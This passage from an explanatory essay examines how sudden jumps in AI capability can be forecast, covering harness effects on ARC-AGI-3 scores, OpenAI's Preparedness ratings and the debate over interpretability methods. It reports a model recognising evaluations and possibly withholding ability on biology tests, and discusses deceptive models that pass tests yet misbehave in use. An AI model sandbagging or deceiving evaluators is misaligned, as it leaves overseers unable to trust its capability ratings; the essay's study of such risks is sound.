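The same model can therefore look like a sudden jump on one measure and an ordinary improvement on another. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called it a "meaningful step change". But on the Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though Astra cost about 40 per cent as much per task. On Epoch's index, Astra beat the previous record by about 4.5 points, which was the biggest single gain since December 2024 but only about four months of progress at the usual rate.

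### How the test setup changes the size of a jump

A language model plays a game through a harness, a program that passes it the state of the game, returns its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work.

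Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

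News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which was scored using the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gain of 92 points, but the like-for-like gain is 55. TNW admits its launch coverage made the same mistake.

In July, five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI showed how much the harness mattered. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting Sol keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. This suggested that Sol's low official score understated what such models could do. Researchers found this by changing the test conditions, without examining any circuits.

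Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, but its weights are identical in both harnesses, so no measurement of the weights alone could predict the difference. A forecast from a model's internals would also have to specify the harness, or measure the activations while the model used that harness.

ARC Prize also bases its account of how Astra plays on behaviour. It describes the model turning each game into a compact set of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. This may well be why Astra learns the games so efficiently, but the account doesn't identify the components that changed between Sol and Astra.

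### How OpenAI decides that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate each new model's dangerous capabilities and decide which safeguards the model needs. The two levels that matter most are "High" and "Critical". A model rated Critical in cybersecurity could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them with little or no human guidance.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment |
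|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol is High in cybersecurity but not Critical |
| August | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical |

The August warning came from preliminary evaluations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating about three weeks later, after it had "run additional evaluations" (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The warning gave OpenAI time to pause work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. But because the model already existed, this was early detection more than a forecast.

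The results for Sol contained an earlier hint. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, reports that Sol could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. A model that can do most of the steps may need only a modest improvement to do them all, just as modest gains on each token can produce a jump in exact-match scores. The card also warned that defenders' advantage might shrink as models got better at attacking. It gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the warning as a forecast.

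OpenAI also uses tests of performance to judge whether a model could speed up AI research. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public at that level. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, lists five tests behind the rating:

- finding out why a research experiment failed
- writing a faster version of a calculation for an OpenAI chip
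- cutting the time needed to train a small language model
- improving a trained model on a chosen task
- building models for machine-learning competitions

The system card also includes OpenAI's version of Epoch's index. thezvi finds a huge jump on the third test but thinks the index has too few data points to show whether progress is above trend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports smaller gains of 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on a test of scientific work.

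Ratings based on performance assume that a model does its best, and there is some reason to doubt this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. Its scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests fell slightly, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model was holding back, but the two groups may have tested different skills. Researchers can't tell from a drop in scores which explanation is right. They might be able to tell from the model's activations, if they could find a reliable internal sign that a model knows an answer and is withholding it.

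### What OpenAI uses model internals for

The clearest use of internals in the GPT-5.6 card is as a safeguard. OpenAI runs classifiers on the activations of Sol and Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, while they answer questions in sensitive areas. If the activations suggest that an answer is becoming unsafe, the system can stop it before the model finishes. These classifiers monitor individual answers from a model already in use, so they don't predict what a future model will be able to do.

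The card contains a forecast made before release, based only on the model's outputs. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and counted how many of the new replies broke OpenAI's rules. From this it predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate the harassment policy.

Overall, OpenAI expected Sol to break the rules about as often as GPT-5.5. It predicted a significant change in only two categories. Disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. OpenAI used a lenient significance test and didn't correct for the number of categories, so either change could be due to chance.

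To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's real conversations. The violation rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, which is accurate enough to detect a doubling in a common kind of violation. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method. The simulation also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one, so the forecast would miss any different requests that Sol's new abilities attracted.

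OpenAI has continued with this approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated coding work inside the company. For dangerous capabilities, the headings in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) refer to "evaluations used to assess" each level.

There is no clear public example of a developer using circuits, or any other internal measure, to forecast that a model would reach one of these thresholds. Developers may still do such work privately, and they have security reasons not to describe everything they know about a model that can break into well-protected systems.

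## Is it a mistake in principle to explain a complex system through its parts?

Developers may rely on behavioural tests simply because circuit analysis isn't ready yet. Some critics go further and argue that a large neural network is a complex system, like the weather or an economy, and that researchers shouldn't expect to explain such systems through their parts. If they are right, better tools for finding circuits won't make sudden changes much easier to foresee. Their arguments are strong objections to cataloguing individual neurons, but much weaker objections to looking for the few internal quantities that a change depends on.

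### Taking a system apart and putting it back together

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the classic statement of the idea in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that large things obey the same basic laws as the particles they are made of, but denied that someone who knows those laws can derive from them how large systems behave. Krakauer and colleagues explain that he was especially interested in symmetry. For example, the basic laws are the same at every point in space, but the atoms in a crystal sit at particular points, so physicists need new concepts to describe the crystal.

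In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call neural networks a prime example of the pitfalls of reductionism. Researchers know every weight and operation exactly and can change any of them, yet they still don't understand the system.

However, a circuit is already a much coarser description than a list of weights. Nanda and colleagues described their addition network as rotations at five frequencies, and they found this description by studying a network that already worked. Anderson had no objection to explaining a known whole through its parts. He pointed to the difficulty of predicting the whole from the parts, and Nanda and colleagues met this difficulty too, because they couldn't tell from the circuit when the network would generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the same problem more generally, arguing that low-level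 explanations may be hard or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, just as physicists don't generally know whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics.

Anderson's point is therefore a bigger obstacle to forecasting than to explanation. But a forecast may require reconstructing only a small part of the system. Howe's combined warning for induction, for example, used only one attention head and one behavioural sign.

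### Compression and edge cases

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott apply the complex-systems argument to AI in their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to specific neurons and circuits.

They point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in only about a paragraph at once, or less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to compress the model more than a billionfold. If that were possible, developers could presumably replace the model with something far simpler. Any explanation people can grasp must therefore leave out most of what the model does, including how it handles edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule covers. Many of the risks arise in these cases.

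This is a good argument against explaining a whole model, but an explanation of one transition has much less to cover. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. It spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, yet its discoverers could describe it in a few sentences. Early neurons detect small edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. One of the researchers then used the description to set the weights of a new version by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook note that the same patterns often recur many times within a network, which makes it less complex than its size suggests.

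Curves may be an unusually easy case. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who found that faithfully describing a language model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for simple requests. This is evidence for Hendrycks and Hiscott's position, and it comes from a laboratory that is optimistic about circuits.

Lost edge cases are a bigger problem for most whole-model measures, though, than for a circuit diagram that omits most of the model. Average loss, for example, reduces the whole model to one number. Studying a model's internals has also exposed at least one edge case that testing could easily miss. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this, but that it was easy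 to explain and predict once researchers knew that some of CLIP's neurons respond to both images and text. Testers could have found the fault by sticking labels on objects, but they would have needed a reason to try that.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the field has a poor record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and the parts they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. When researchers replaced some layers of an image classifier with random values, they saw little change in the maps that were supposed to show which parts of an image it relied on. In March 2025, Google DeepMind scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

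Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability methods did not outperform black-box baselines at the time. They also concede that neurons, attention heads and layers are not natural units, because a single neuron or head often does several unrelated jobs. These problems are reasons to distrust particular tools, but they don't show that a model can't be explained through its parts. Researchers at OpenAI later used a sparse autoencoder to find the toxic persona feature, whose activation rose before the score on their misalignment test did. Few of the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list were attempts to predict a transition.

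### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. The persona vectors and activation steering described earlier are examples. Researchers start with a concept, such as honesty, and find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to it. They can then measure how far the activations point in that direction on a new input, or push them further in that direction to make the model more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge.

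In support of this approach, they note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that single components reveal far less than the organisation between them. Work on induction heads partly supports this. Singh and colleagues could switch off the strongest head with little harm because seven others did the same job, and Tigges and colleagues saw tasks move from one head to another. But both studies found this by measuring individual heads.

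Like circuit analysis, representation engineering is limited because researchers have to choose the concept beforehand. A direction for honesty won't reveal a new ability that nobody has thought to look for. Representation engineering has also been better at detecting sudden changes than at anticipating them. Nghiem and colleagues' trait directions, for example, gave almost no advance warning.

Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with circuit researchers mainly about which internal units to study. Very little of their argument supports relying on benchmark scores or average loss alone.

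### When a coarse description is enough

Krakauer and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a higher-level description is good enough. A coarse description Z screens off the details X if someone who already knows Z would not predict any better by learning X as well:

P(future | Z, X) = P(future | Z)

An engineer who knows the strength and stiffness of the steel can design a bridge without quantum mechanics, because knowing what the electrons are doing would not change the design. Replacing detailed variables with a few summary ones is called coarse-graining.

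Whether a description passes this test depends on what someone wants to predict. The two-layer linear network described earlier provides a simple example. With one weight in each layer, its output depends only on their product, a = w₁w₂. For predicting its current answers, the product screens off the separate weights. For predicting how it will learn, it does not. If the weights can differ, the learning equation becomes

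τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)

Suppose that two networks are learning the same pattern, with s = 1.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.01 |
| Product, a | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss, (s − a)² | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.02 | 1.0001 |
| Time to reach half strength | 2.3τ | 0.6τ |

At the start, the two networks give the same answer to every question, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. But B learns the pattern almost four times as fast. Its loss initially falls 50 times faster, so an observer could soon detect the difference by measuring the loss twice. The sum of the squared weights differs between the networks from the start, and together with the product it is enough to predict the rest of training. Because that sum is an aggregate internal measure, the forecast requires looking inside the network but not singling out either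 weight.

Emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' stricter sense, mentioned earlier, typically requires at least some of the following conditions.

| Condition | What researchers would need to find |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly, and its new organisation calls for a new description |
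| Compression | The model uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently |
| Novel bases | The model has developed an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities |
| Generalisation | Abilities that arose from one task help with different tasks |

A jump in a test score doesn't meet any of these conditions by itself. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last piece is added. Its performance then jumps, but they would not call the jump emergent. The network that learned modular addition is a better candidate for emergence, since it developed a compact code based on a few frequencies and used it to calculate its answers.

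A language model's behaviour is especially weak evidence of emergence because training adjusts every parameter individually, using text that is already full of structure. Training may therefore have built an ability piece by piece, without any simpler organisation forming. The pressure and temperature of a gas, by contrast, come from large numbers of simple, nearly identical molecules that nobody arranged. Krakauer and colleagues cite a study as a possible example of real emergence. In that study, a model's loss dropped as it acquired a new grammatical structure. This description fits Chen and colleagues' work on BERT.

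A scaling law that predicts the loss of a larger model is useful in practice whether or not anything inside the model has reorganised. But this kind of forecasting is useful only when it is accurate, and the scaling forecasts covered earlier were much less reliable for abilities than for loss.

### Is running the model the only way to find out?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay from 2022, bases a more radical argument on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no shorter way to work out its result than to run it. Astronomers can calculate Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through the years in between, but ecologists often can't predict how an ecosystem will respond to an invasive species, even if they can explain the outcome afterwards.

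The essay suggests that advanced AI systems will be irreducible when they interact with complex environments. If so, studying a system's circuits would provide no shortcut, and the most efficient way to learn what it will do would be to run it in the same environment. The essay cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons upwards, whose failure it attributes to irreducibility. It adds that coarse models can still make reliable predictions of limited scope. For example, an ecologist may be able to predict the mix of species in a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap.

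Several readers replied in the comments that detailed knowledge can also support coarse predictions. One wrote that nobody can predict each move of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. To take an invented example, suppose a simulation moves cars around a ring road by a rule so complicated that only running the simulation can show where a given car will be after a million steps. If the rule never adds or removes a car, anyone who reads the rule can still say how many cars there will be.

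Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study neural networks can also read every weight and activation, run the same network repeatedly, and change one thing at a time. Another reader objected to treating irreducibility as all-or-nothing, since coarse models predict new situations well in chemistry but poorly in ecology.

The evidence on training favours this last view. Scaling laws work, and Aoyama and colleagues used batch size and sequence length to estimate when induction heads form, so training is not irreducible in every respect. Differences between seeds look much harder to predict without measurements taken during the run, such as Howe's.

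Where irreducibility holds, it rules out shortcuts based on past test scores as well as those based on circuits, so it doesn't favour studying the whole model over studying its parts.

### When the underlying mechanism changes

The best reason to study mechanisms is that a summary of past behaviour can stop working without warning. For example, the ideal gas law correctly predicts that steam shrinks by about 12 per cent when it cools from 150 °C to 101 °C at normal pressure. For the next two degrees, the law predicts a further half a per cent, but the steam condenses and its volume collapses, the reverse of the boiling described earlier. In 1873, the physicist Johannes van der Waals modified the law to include the fact that molecules take up space and attract each other. His equation allows for condensation, although it doesn't follow any individual molecule.

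AI forecasts have failed in a similar way. A trend fitted to Epoch's index before reasoning models arrived would have missed the acceleration that followed, and Howe's forecasts of grokking failed when interventions changed the weight norm. By contrast, Varma and colleagues used their theory of competing circuits to predict ungrokking before they looked for it.

However, knowing a mechanism does not guarantee a correct prediction. Howe's warning based on the previous-token head also gave the wrong date when the learning rate changed, because the same mechanism formed at a different speed.

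Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives another reason to look inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). If a model is deceiving people, they can't rely on its behaviour to reveal the deception. Such a model could behave well in every test and then badly in use, with no change in its weights. Amodei wants interpretability to become an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected this to take five to ten years, though Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

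In an early trial at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. This tested whether the teams could diagnose an existing flaw, which is easier than foreseeing a new one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think Amodei's MRI comparison better describes representation engineering, because a real MRI scan detects blood flow and shows which regions of the brain are active but can't trace thoughts neuron by neuron. They have a point, since the possibility of deception is a reason to monitor a model's internals but doesn't show that researchers need complete circuits to do so.

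Studying a model's internal components also leaves out whatever surrounds the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that people usually interact with a larger system, which may include tools, several models and a program that controls them. For example, Astra scored differently on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Olsson and colleagues suggested that sudden changes could connect circuits to scaling laws. The formation of induction heads is a good candidate for this connection because it is visible both in the average loss and inside the model, and a theory of it would have to explain both.

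In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a broader division of labour. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology, and what they call learning mechanics to physics. Learning mechanics would be a mathematical theory of training that predicts aggregate quantities from basic principles.

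One of their comparisons shows what such a theory might offer a forecaster. Engineers can predict whether a fluid will flow smoothly through a pipe or become turbulent by calculating its Reynolds number:

Re = density × speed × pipe diameter / viscosity

Flow in a pipe is usually smooth when this number is below about 2,000 and turbulent when it is well above that. Calculating the exact path of a turbulent fluid is extremely difficult, but predicting whether the flow will be turbulent takes only four measurements. Aoyama and colleagues found a modest counterpart in AI, a boundary for induction heads that uses two statistics of the training text and no information about the network's components.

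Learning mechanics can go further, as the linear network shows. Simon and colleagues describe a law that, in such networks, the difference between matching squared quantities in neighbouring layers stays constant under idealised training. In the example above, this difference is w₁² − w₂², which stays at 0 for network A and 0.9999 for network B throughout training. It therefore distinguishes the two networks in a way that their outputs do not. Researchers have since found similar constants in some nonlinear networks, though ordinary training changes them slightly.

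Simon and colleagues expect interpretability and learning mechanics to help each other. Interpretability researchers have already found specific things for theorists to explain, such as induction heads and the frequencies in arithmetic networks. In return, theorists could work out when it is safe to assume that a model's features correspond to directions, or that a circuit occupies only a small part of the network.

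Learning mechanics is still mostly a research programme. Simon and colleagues accept that most large-scale statistics of neural networks don't seem to follow a simple law, and that a theory of language models will take considerable time. They also say that learning mechanics would be too low-level to explain by itself what a model's computations mean, which a developer worried about deception would need to know.

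In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call the choice between mechanism and behaviour "at best, misleading". Scientists usually start from behaviour that needs explaining, then use further behaviour to rule out hypotheses about the mechanism. A model's mistakes on unusual inputs can be especially informative, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. Zhong and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence when they used outputs to tell the Clock algorithm from the Pizza. Knowledge of the tokeniser likewise suggested why Pythia's output changed between 2020 and 2021.

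Williams and colleagues also respond to the charge that circuit researchers are reductionists. Biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and don't regard the smallest as the most real. Someone looking for mechanisms in a neural network can therefore choose whichever level best serves their purpose, including the patterns of activity that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

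If any level can be the right one, a researcher whose forecast fails can always say that they should have used another. To rule this out, researchers have to choose the level and the prediction before the run begins, as Howe did for the combined warning.
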